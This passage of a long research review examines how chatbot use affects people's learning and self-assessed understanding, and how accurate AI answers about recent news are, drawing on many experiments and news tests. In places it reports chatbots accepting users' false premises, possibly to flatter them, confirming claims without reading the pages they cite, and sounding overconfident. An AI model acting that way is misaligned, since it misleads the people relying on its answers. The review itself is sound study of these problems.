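1. Asking takes less effort than working out an answer.
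2. She therefore asks before she has tried.
3. With fewer attempts, she gets less practice and picks up less of the background knowledge that later explanations depend on.
4. She doesn't notice, because the answers leave her feeling that she understands.
5. She asks sooner the next time.

Losing practice would be enough to make a person worse at explaining things. A false feeling of understanding and a habit of asking AI sooner would keep the loss growing, whereas someone who noticed that she could no longer explain things could start practicing again.

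### Asking before trying

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a mental task to a tool to save effort. People did this with notes and calculators long before AI. *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, a paper on AI and text quality in higher education, describes an experiment in which people did online research with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT users reported a lower mental load but engaged with the material in less depth than the search engine users.

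People also ask AI for help too early even when they know it is bad for them. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes chess learners who could call on AI help whenever they liked. They later told researchers they knew that overusing it would hurt their learning, but used it anyway in difficult positions. Tests weeks after the training still showed the difference in their play.

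But asking a chatbot first reduces people's practice at explaining only if they would otherwise have tried. A chess learner has to make some move, whereas someone who sees a headline about HAWK can turn the page, and before chatbots most people presumably did. Someone who would have turned the page loses no practice by asking, and may learn something. Experiments tend to miss such cases because they pay the comparison group to try.

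### Taking the help away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the US. In the first, everyone got 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the group did the last three problems alone. The control group worked without help throughout.

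The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes. These are the results for the final three problems, which nobody had help with:

| Experiment | People analyzed | Correct, after using AI | Correct, control group | Effect size (d) | Skipped, AI group and control group |
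|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% and 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% and 1% |

The effect size d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions. But such people in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI group.

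In the second experiment, everyone took a short pretest without AI, and the researchers used that to decide whom to exclude instead. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. Over three problems, a six-point gap is about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The difference in skipping also became too small to distinguish from chance, though it was clear again in the reading experiment.

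Skipped problems count as unsolved, so skipping accounts for some of the AI group's shortfall in correct answers. In all three experiments, the gap in skipping is about half the gap in correct answers. So even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped, about half of the shortfall came from failed attempts.

Those failures may only reflect missing practice. By the end, the control group in the second experiment had worked through 11 problems after the pretest and seen the correct solution after each mistake. The AI group got much less of this practice and feedback because it copied answers. A third group that spent the same ten minutes on something unrelated would have shown whether AI made people worse or practice made the others better. The answer matters a lot for the claim that AI makes people less willing to try, and little for the weaker claim that asking AI reduces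 practice.

Liu and colleagues favor the stronger claim and suggest two reasons for it. People who see an AI finish tasks in seconds may come to expect that speed, so unaided work feels harder than it used to. They also miss the chance to find out what they can do by themselves. Both reasons are plausible, but participants earned the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it. People who have just been copying answers may see little reason to struggle with fractions for no extra pay, but may still be willing to make the effort when something depends on it.

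### Answers and hints

After the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most had used it to get answers:

| Group | Share of AI group | Correct on the final problems | Change from own pretest | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 61% | 65% | −11 points | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | +5 points | 5% |
| Didn't use the AI | 12% | 89% | +11 points | 7% |
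| Control group | | 77% | +1 point | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and those who asked for answers did much worse. But because participants chose how to use the AI, these results don't show that asking for answers does the harm or that asking for hints is safe. People who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group, although neither group used it, most likely because people who turn down answers are more interested in fractions or better at them.

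The groups' pretest scores didn't differ significantly, but the pretest had only three easy problems and could have missed differences between the groups. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against reading this comparison as cause and effect. To test for cause and effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get hints or answers, as some tutoring trials do.

### From minutes to months

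A ten-minute fractions exercise can't show how a year of daily chatbot use affects someone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) provides the longest-running evidence, analyzing millions of interactions on a commercial math platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The researchers estimated AI's effect from differences in how susceptible problems were to AI and in whether students worked under supervision, rather than by assigning students to use it. They found that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them.

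This is good evidence that relying on AI reduces practice outside the laboratory, at least for schoolwork. The paper also cites a randomized trial in which high-school students with GPT-4 did 48% better in practice sessions and 17% worse in a later exam without it. But students have assigned work and deadlines, which give them a reason to take shortcuts that someone asking about HAWK out of curiosity doesn't have.

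Other research on education is more favorable. *The calculator analogy* summarizes four large meta-analyses from 2025, which found that students who used language models tended to achieve and learn more. One of them found smaller and more fragile gains in autonomy. How far these findings conflict with Liu's depends on whether students took the final tests without AI, and on what their teachers had them do with it. Improvement on an essay that a chatbot helped write is weak evidence of what the student can now explain.

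### Four weeks of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested something closer to how people use AI for news. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they held sessions with the same 67 people in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated fakes. They then discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

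The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But on the new items at the end of each session, accuracy fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4. People recognized real news about as well as before, but their accuracy at spotting fakes fell by about 13 points every two weeks.

The 15.3-point decline is measured from a week 0 test that participants took after their first conversations with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from before the study started. The later tests behind the figure also came straight after AI use. On the tests at the start of each session, when people had been away from the study's chatbot for two weeks, the decline by week 4 was only 6.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the result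 is compatible with a serious loss or with none.

Rani and colleagues suggest that the sharper fall after AI use comes partly from short-term dependence or tiredness, and that people recovered between sessions. The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom with the study could also be a cause. A stronger finding is that after two sessions with a chatbot that explained the evidence and was nearly always right, people were no better at judging news at the start of the third session than at the start of the first.

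About a quarter of participants came to believe that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes, even as accuracy in the study declined. The researchers used such comments to sort participants into types, and classed about a fifth as "dependency developers" who became more passive. The types are loosely defined, since the paper quotes one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both growing dependence and growing skepticism.

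### Summaries and links

Without a chatbot, the HAWK reader might read the news reports herself. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared learning from AI summaries with learning from ordinary search results in seven experiments with 10,462 people. In a typical experiment, participants learned how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for a friend.

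According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), people who had used AI spent less time learning than people who had used web search, and said they had learned less. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and resembled other people's advice more closely. Another 1,501 people, who rated the advice without knowing where it came from, found the advice based on AI less helpful and less trustworthy.

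*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether the difference arose because the chatbot provided less information than the websites. Researchers gave 1,979 people the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary, and those who got the summary still wrote thinner advice. Another experiment compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overview and had a similar outcome.

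Adding links to the AI's answer didn't help. Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, explains that once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to dig into the sources. The finding fits Nguyen's account of clarity as a signal to stop thinking. People who had to assemble an answer from several pages spent longer on it and had more to say at the end.

Still, participants who learned less had also spent less time, and outside a study they could use that time to learn something else. If a summary taught somebody 70% as much in half the time, she could read about two subjects and learn more in total. She would know less about each, but she may prefer that. Hedrih also points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People with a stake in the result, such as a gardener who has already bought the seeds, might read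 more carefully.

### Who stops engaging

Averages can hide opposite changes in different people. The Russian magazine Afisha Daily reports on a study in the journal SAGE Open that followed 90 education postgraduates over two semesters. The students worked in teams of five and could use ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other tools, and the researchers recorded how they did so.

Overall, the students did the opposite of what the chain predicts. Over time, they copied finished answers less often and more often asked the AI to suggest ideas, compare solutions or check whether something was true. The strongest students kept criticizing and reworking its answers throughout, and those in the middle showed no clear trend. But among the weakest students, checking and reworking fell from 33.2% to 8.9% of their AI use.

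The study had no control group, so the weakest students might have disengaged from their coursework even without AI. Teammates also influence each other, so 90 students in 18 teams provide less evidence than 90 students working alone would. Even so, the result fits an earlier experiment reported in *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024), in which 92 participants learned with chatbots, search engines and books. The paper found that passive learning depended more on the student's competence than on the tool.

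If this pattern holds for adults who follow the news, the same chatbot would affect the cryptographer and the nurse differently. The cryptographer knows enough about lattices to challenge an explanation of HAWK, and gets practice by doing so. The nurse doesn't know enough to challenge it, so on that subject she is in the same position as the weak students. Rapid technical change puts nearly everyone in that position several times a month.

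### The illusion of explanatory depth

The illusion of explanatory depth, which Messeri and Crockett feared AI would give scientists, also affects people's grasp of everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings of their own understanding fell once they had tried to explain.

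Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, movie plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later experiments in *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* found that people did overrate their understanding of familiar movie plots, but again not of common procedures.

One reason may be that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. Similarly, a HAWK reader who knows that digital signatures prove who sent a message can easily feel she knows how they prove it. People are likely to overrate their understanding most on subjects full of mechanisms, such as new technology.

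Searching the web can inflate people's sense of how well they can explain things on their own. The psychologist Matthew Fisher and two colleagues published nine experiments on this in 2015. Half of the participants searched the web for answers to questions such as why the moon has phases, while the others received the same answers directly. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help, and the searchers rated themselves higher. Searching had this effect even when it turned up nothing useful.

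Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments and found a possible cause. People who saw a list of search results with short previews before reading the explanations became as confident as people who had searched. The previews seem to make the explanations feel familiar. But Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changed how people judged their own knowledge.

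### When the same text comes from a chatbot

Nguyen's hypothesis that fluent explanations make people stop too early left open whether chatbots are worse than other sources. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) tested something close to this with 102 university students and four questions, such as how zippers work. They used ChatGPT to prepare an explanation for each question in advance. One group got the prepared text by asking a customized chatbot, another read the same text on screen without knowing its source, and a control group got no text. The students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote their explanations, and then rated them.

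The students who asked the chatbot lowered their ratings most, by about half a point more on a seven-point scale than students who had read the same text and 0.9 points more than the control group. They also wrote shorter explanations. According to the study's preprint, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, their explanations were also less accurate than those of students who read the text directly.

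Since the words were the same, the difference must come from asking a chatbot for them or from knowing that it had supplied them. Perhaps students read less carefully when they felt they could ask again. With about 34 students per group, the evidence for a difference from students who just read the text is only moderately strong (p = 0.03), and the comparison needs repeating. Encouragingly, the chatbot users discovered their mistake as soon as they tried to write the explanation down, which takes a few minutes.

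Other experiments suggest that people misjudge their own performance when AI helps them. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that people who solved logic puzzles with AI couldn't accurately tell how well they had done. They had mostly pasted in the question and accepted the reply. The researchers suggested that a fluent answer might have dulled the feeling of difficulty that normally warns people they could be wrong.

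### How AI can also lower confidence

Two experiments from 2026, one with 223 students at the University of New Hampshire and the other with 290 people recruited online, appear to contradict this. In a design partly like Fisher's, some participants used ChatGPT to find answers to a set of questions, while the rest thought about the answers without help. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to new, unrelated questions. The ChatGPT users were less confident than the others, whereas Fisher's web searchers had been more confident.

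| Experiments | What people did | Comparison group | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Searched the web | Read the same answers | Unrelated topics | Searchers were more confident |
| Aslanov and Felmer | Asked a chatbot | Read the same answers, or got none | The topics they had asked about | Chatbot users overrated themselves most |
| New Hampshire | Asked ChatGPT | Thought about the questions unaided | Unrelated topics | ChatGPT users were less confident |

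The two chatbot results are compatible because they concern different topics. A clear explanation of zippers makes zippers feel familiar, but it doesn't make speedometers feel any more familiar. It may even show readers how much a proper explanation involves, so that when asked about speedometers, they realize they couldn't explain them.

Some evidence supports this kind of spillover. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining one thing can expose people's overconfidence about an unrelated one. People who had tried to explain a helicopter or a zipper also lowered their ratings of how well they understood speedometers. The parallel is imperfect, because those people had struggled to write an explanation themselves, while the people in New Hampshire had ChatGPT write it for them.

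The New Hampshire study is harder to reconcile with Fisher's, since both asked about unrelated topics. Their comparison groups may explain the different results. Fisher's comparison group read the same answers as the searchers, so only the searching differed, while the New Hampshire comparison group read nothing. If any good explanation makes people more modest about other subjects, an encyclopedia might have lowered their confidence as much as ChatGPT did. Or people who search may feel they found the answer themselves, while people who ask a chatbot can see that the chatbot did the explaining. An experiment with all three groups (chatbot, search and plain text) and both kinds of question could distinguish between these possibilities.

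If both chatbot results hold up, the HAWK reader would overrate her grasp of HAWK after asking about it, and feel less able to explain next month's attack on some other scheme. Overrating her grasp would stop her from checking what she had learned, and feeling less able might discourage her from trying to explain the new attack. But people usually overrate themselves, so losing some confidence could also make her more realistic. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to compare her confidence with explanations she had written herself.

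This makes the claim that "the answer still feels understood" narrower than it sounds. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that people will increasingly believe they understand things as search engines and AI make information easier to get. That may be true of the subjects they ask about, but the New Hampshire result is a reason to doubt that the feeling spreads to other subjects.

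### Whether people ask sooner the next time

The last claim in the chain is that a single loss becomes a habit, and it has the least evidence from AI. In web search, though, Bittner and Storm replicated the finding that looking up some information online makes people more likely to look up other information online. In four further experiments, reported in *Investigating the Metacognitive Mechanisms Underlying the Internet Fixation Effect* (2022), they found no evidence that this happens because searching makes people doubt their own memories.

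So even if ChatGPT lowers people's confidence about other subjects, that may not be why they return to it. Liu's idea that people get used to fast answers would explain the habit without any loss of confidence. If Liu is right, people who have used a chatbot should give up sooner on the next question even when they think they could answer it. The higher skip rates in two of Liu's experiments are consistent with this, but skipping a fraction problem isn't the same as choosing to ask an AI about it.

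In the MIT study, the share of participants' messages that expressed agreement with the chatbot rose over time from 20.9% to 28.5%, by a count of keywords. Agreeing more often was also sensible, since the chatbot was nearly always right. The students in the SAGE Open study became more demanding users overall, so practice with AI can build better habits as well as worse ones.

### A trial that could settle it

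None of these experiments asked people to explain a new development over several months. Participants worked on fractions, zippers and vegetable gardens, which many textbooks and websites already explain. Even the MIT study's news items included a photograph of aircraft wreckage from 1997. The newest model in these experiments was GPT-5, from August 2025. The age of the models matters less for Liu's results than for open-ended questions, where a better explainer might teach people more or give them even less reason to try. In Liu's study, the researchers supplied the solutions, so a better model could hardly have been more accurate.

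A useful trial would recruit adults who already use chatbots and run for six months. Each week, participants would learn about a real development from that week, such as an attack, a drug or a law. The researchers would assign them at random to four groups:

- The first would ask a current chatbot whatever they liked.
- The second would read explanations written by the same chatbot, but as ordinary articles that they couldn't question.
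- The third would use news reports and web links, with AI summaries switched off.
- The fourth would have no weekly task, to show what happens to people who mostly ignore such news.

Once a month, all participants would get the original announcement of a development that was new to them and have 20 minutes to work on it without AI. They would first predict how well they could explain the development, then write an explanation and say what would follow if one of the facts were different. Graders wouldn't know which group each explanation came from, and participants would earn more for better explanations, to discourage skipping.

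In a separate task, people would have access to a chatbot, and the researchers would time how long they tried on their own before opening it. The researchers would test everyone again two months after the weekly tasks ended, to distinguish a lasting loss from the slump right after AI use that the MIT study may have measured.

The trial would need about 392 people in each group to finish for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in Liu's second experiment (d = 0.2). In the MIT study, 27% dropped out within four weeks. At that rate, the researchers would need to recruit about 535 people per group, or 2,140 in all, but a six-month trial would probably lose a larger share. If 392 people per group finished and the measured difference was zero, the margin of error would be about 0.14, small enough to rule out an effect of 0.2.

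If the chain is right, the chatbot group's unaided explanations would fall further behind the link readers' each month, the gap would remain two months later, and the group would open the chatbot sooner and sooner. If the people who read articles fell just as far behind, the cause would be ready-made explanations in general, including those in newspapers. If the chatbot users did worse than the link readers but better than the people with no weekly task, whether the chatbot had helped or hurt them would depend on what they would have done without it. Someone who used to read three reports on every attack would have lost something by switching, while someone who used to skip the story would have gained.

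## How accurate AI explanations of new developments are

A chatbot helps someone who used to skip stories about cyberattacks only if its explanations are right. Chatbots can explain well how digital signatures work because textbooks have long covered the subject, but that is weak evidence of how well they explain an attack announced yesterday.

### Why new events are harder

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date. It has no information about later events unless someone provides it or the model searches the web. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates that date by testing a model on 1,713 questions about news events and finding where its accuracy drops. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on facts that had changed since its training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Without search, the model got only 23% of the open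 questions right.

Searching helps only if somebody has published a good account. In the first days after a discovery, a chatbot may find only the discoverer's own announcement, which is often promotional, and reports that repeat it. For example, SC Media's brief on HAWK was based on the Hacker News article, so the two count as one source. If experts haven't yet agreed on what a discovery means, there is no settled answer to find.

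A reader may not notice from her own experience that a chatbot is less accurate about recent events. Suppose it is right about 98% of settled questions but only 75% of questions about the past week, and one in ten of her questions is about the past week. It will be right about 96% of the time overall. If she trusts it that much on recent news too, one in four of the answers she accepts about the past week will be wrong.

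### How a chatbot builds an answer from the web

A chatbot with web search goes through several steps, and an error at any of them can spoil the answer.

| Step | What can go wrong | If the question is whether HAWK is still in NIST's contest |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | The model answers from its training data | It calls HAWK a promising candidate |
| Write a search query | The query has the wrong subject or date | It searches for the candidates of 2025 |
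| Get a list of results | Older pages outrank the right one | The designers' withdrawal is missing |
| Open and read pages | The model reads only the short previews | It sees a line calling HAWK a candidate |
| Choose between accounts | It picks an old or irrelevant one | It prefers SC Media's brief to the withdrawal |
| Write and cite | It drops a condition or links to the wrong page | It gives no date for its newest source |

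Walters and colleagues cite a test in which four models searched for 88% to 94% of the questions that needed it. Failing to read the results is a bigger problem than failing to search. On August 8, 2026, the researchers asked Luna to check the claim that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It ran one search, got 18 results and opened none of them. It then confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

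When Luna searched with its normal tool, it opened no page 54% of the time. The researchers also gave identical search results to seven model setups. Answers based only on previews were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. This gap might arise because models skip pages more often on harder questions, so the researchers also put the right page into the prompt for 50 sports claims. Google's Gemma 4 accepted 14 outdated claims when it had to find the page itself, but none when it was given the page.

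A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still accepted eight. The researchers examined, layer by layer, how such models process football transfers. In Qwen's failures, the page influenced the model enough to put the player's new club ahead until the final layers, where the old club overtook it and became the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether most errors come from finding evidence or from using it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traced over 70% of errors to finding no useful page or finding a similar page with different details. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models more often failed after they had the evidence. Hu and colleagues reran each failed question with only the right pages, then with the other pages added. If the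 model succeeded the first time but failed the second, they attributed the failure to distraction by the added pages.

Both findings could be right. Suzgun's questions asked for details from a story published that day, so the main difficulty was finding the story. Hu's questions concerned facts with several versions online, such as who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year. An old page correctly names two people who were tied until February 2024, while a newer one correctly says that Taylor Swift leads among artists, so picking the newest page doesn't work. The main danger may therefore change from finding too little on the first day to finding too many versions later.

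### What the error rates measure

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the best-known test of how chatbots answer questions about news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems, such as links that didn't support the claim, were the most common and appeared in 31% of answers. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% and missing context in 14%.

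Answers about fast-moving stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Several answers named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and one of them, from Copilot, also gave the date he died.

Those scores are now out of date. Between December 2024 and mid-2025 alone, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's part of the research fell from 51% to 37%. The journalists were also judging products that compete with their employers, and they had told the assistants to use their outlets' material where possible, which created more chances for sourcing errors.

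The 2025 study does not seem to have had a new round yet. The EBU's campaign was still using it in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish replication presented in January produced similar results.

The newest test on a similar scale is Suzgun's. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots averaged 88%. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and GPT-5 scored 85%. In 2022, the best search-based systems scored about 60% on a weekly news quiz.

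Multiple-choice tests overstate the chatbots' accuracy. With search switched off, models still got 51% to 61% of the questions right, far above the 20% they would get by guessing among five options, so they could often rule out wrong answers without having seen the news. When the chatbots answered one day's questions in their own words, their average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. That is closer to what users experience, although at least one question asked for a detail few people need, exactly when a Lamborghini crashed in Kanpur.

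Some of these errors are also debatable. A BBC Hindi story said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English page that gave 10–12%. The researchers counted this as wrong because it didn't match the story. Substitutions like this help explain why accuracy was only 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

In a third test, the startup Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Long answers have more chances to contain an error, which could help explain why this result looks much worse than Suzgun's. If an answer makes 15 claims and each is 97% likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is 37% (1 − 0.97¹⁵).

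| Test | When | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Answer questions about current affairs | 20% had significant accuracy problems |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Choose among five answers about that day's news | 12% wrong |
| Suzgun and colleagues | April 2026 | Answer such questions freely | About 29% wrong |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Answer questions about elections | 36% had at least one factual error |
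| Walters and colleagues, Luna only | August 2026 | Give the current version of a changed fact | 6.5% wrong, leaving out refusals |

The tests mostly checked names, dates and figures, which are easier to grade than explanations, so these numbers don't measure how often explanations are wrong. A chatbot can correctly state that HAWK's designers withdrew it and still explain wrongly why the attack worked.

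### Summaries that claim more than the research

A summary can also get a study's facts right but draw too broad a conclusion from them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It looked for three changes: from a result about the people studied to a claim about a whole group, from past tense to present, and from a finding to a recommendation. For example, "patients who took the drug slept longer" might become "the drug improves sleep," and then "people with insomnia should take it."

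Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalization of this kind. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts, and the number rose to 80 when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies. Across all the abstracts, summaries by the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals, so models can summarize without this bias.

Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader claims were justified, so these figures aren't rates of false statements. A present-tense sentence about a well-established drug does no harm. But Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues warn in *Generics in science communication* (2025) that an unqualified claim like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" invites overgeneralization, especially when laypeople, scientists and language models interpret it differently.

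The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and most have since been replaced. The newer ones tended to do worse than the older ones, but that trend may not have lasted. The evidence from 2026 is thinner. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers were mostly reliable, but that several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In Suzgun's test, dropped qualifiers, such as "proposed" for a law not yet enacted, caused only 1.5% of errors, though a question about a name or number rarely has a qualifier to drop.

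### The invented disease

In early 2024 the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly linked to computer screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. By April, answers from Copilot described it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and answers from Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which drew on a 2026 report in Nature.

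The team that invented the disease bixonimania had made the hoax obvious. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser," the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated that it was entirely made up. Osmanovic Thunström said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described only symptoms, chatbots suggested ordinary conditions first and reached bixonimania after ruling those out. The hoax also fooled human researchers, who cited bixonimania as an emerging condition in a peer-reviewed paper.

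The experiment gives no error rate, because the reports don't include how often the chatbots repeated the claim, and those 2024 chatbots are long out of date. The experiment does show why a new term is risky. The only warnings that bixonimania was fake were in the team's own papers, so a chatbot that missed them had no independent source to correct it. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, and a chatbot that searches the web can find the correction.

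Full Fact saw the same thing with real rumors in 2026. It tested Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT on claims just before publishing its fact checks, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several models identified a fake photo of a broken Ryanair window as real. All of them identified it correctly after the fact check appeared, though some other errors persisted.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the ordinary apps, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google also said its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact checks were already online, so the retest doesn't show what answers users would have got from the website on the first day.

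### True sentences that mislead

Here is a summary of the HAWK attack: "An AI needed only 60 hours to find a weakness that experts had missed for two years. The attack cuts the strength of HAWK's keys in half. The designers have withdrawn the scheme." Every sentence is roughly true, but a reader could easily conclude that her bank is in danger. The summary leaves out that HAWK was never in use, that its larger versions are still impractical to attack, and that the Leiden researchers think they had been one small step away from finding the weakness.

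A grader who checks the summary one sentence at a time will miss this error of emphasis and give full marks. The journalists in the EBU study came closer to catching such errors because they assessed whether an answer gave a non-expert enough context, but that relies on their judgment of what matters.

Chatbots can also exaggerate a story's importance. The journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy got his news only from chatbots for a month. During that time, ChatGPT wrote that an incident had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas," though the article mentioned no such debate and Roy knew of none, according to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*. People who ask chatbots why news matters can get unsupported answers like this one.

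Leaving out uncertainty misleads in a similar way. The assistants in the EBU study refused only 0.5% of questions, and a BBC reviewer complained that Gemini couldn't say "we don't know." *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. But *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that confident wording isn't an error in itself. Saying flatly that no bank used HAWK is better than hedging about it. The grader has to compare how sure the answer sounds with how strong the evidence was that day.

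### Answers that follow the question

Suppose the clinic owner believes the vendor and asks, "How do I replace my system now that the HAWK attack has made it unsafe?" A good chatbot would tell her that the attack didn't affect her system, but a worse one would list replacements to buy.

Suzgun and colleagues inserted one false detail into each of a set of news questions. Four leading chatbots, which had scored 88% to 96% on the normal versions, fell to between 19% and 70%. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Noticing the false detail didn't guarantee a correct answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly, often because its search had found the real facts.

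A chatbot may accept a false detail to flatter the user, or because it found nothing that contradicts her. To tell these causes apart, researchers could have one user say she thinks HAWK's failure endangers banks and another say she doubts it, then give both chatbots the same pages. If the answers differed, the user's opinion would be the cause.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the user sounded anxious or the situation was severe, so a frightened bank customer might get less help judging the risk than a curious one. A user can ask "Did the attack affect systems like mine?" without assuming the vendor's claim is true.

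### When AI explains AI

A chatbot that explains a new AI model has all these problems and also a conflict of interest, because its developer may have made the new model or may compete with the company that did. A model also cannot rely on its training to describe its own release, because its training data was collected before the release.

Commercial arrangements also affect which independent reports a chatbot can use. In Suzgun's test, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The researchers think the difference is partly due to how far each company complies with the BBC's restrictions on AI firms. A user who asks about an AI company's latest product doesn't see which critical articles the chatbot couldn't access.

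None of the tests above checked whether chatbots favor their makers. A simple test would be to ask each company's chatbot about similar events at every company, such as safety failures or disputed benchmark scores. Experts would then rate how serious each answer made the event sound, without knowing which chatbot wrote it. If Claude described Anthropic's failures more mildly than the other chatbots did, but didn't do the same for OpenAI's failures, that would be evidence of bias.

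The graders need to be independent as well. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions for Suzgun's test and then scored highest, less than one point ahead of Grok 4. The researchers warn against reading much into such a small lead.

### Compared with what people would otherwise read

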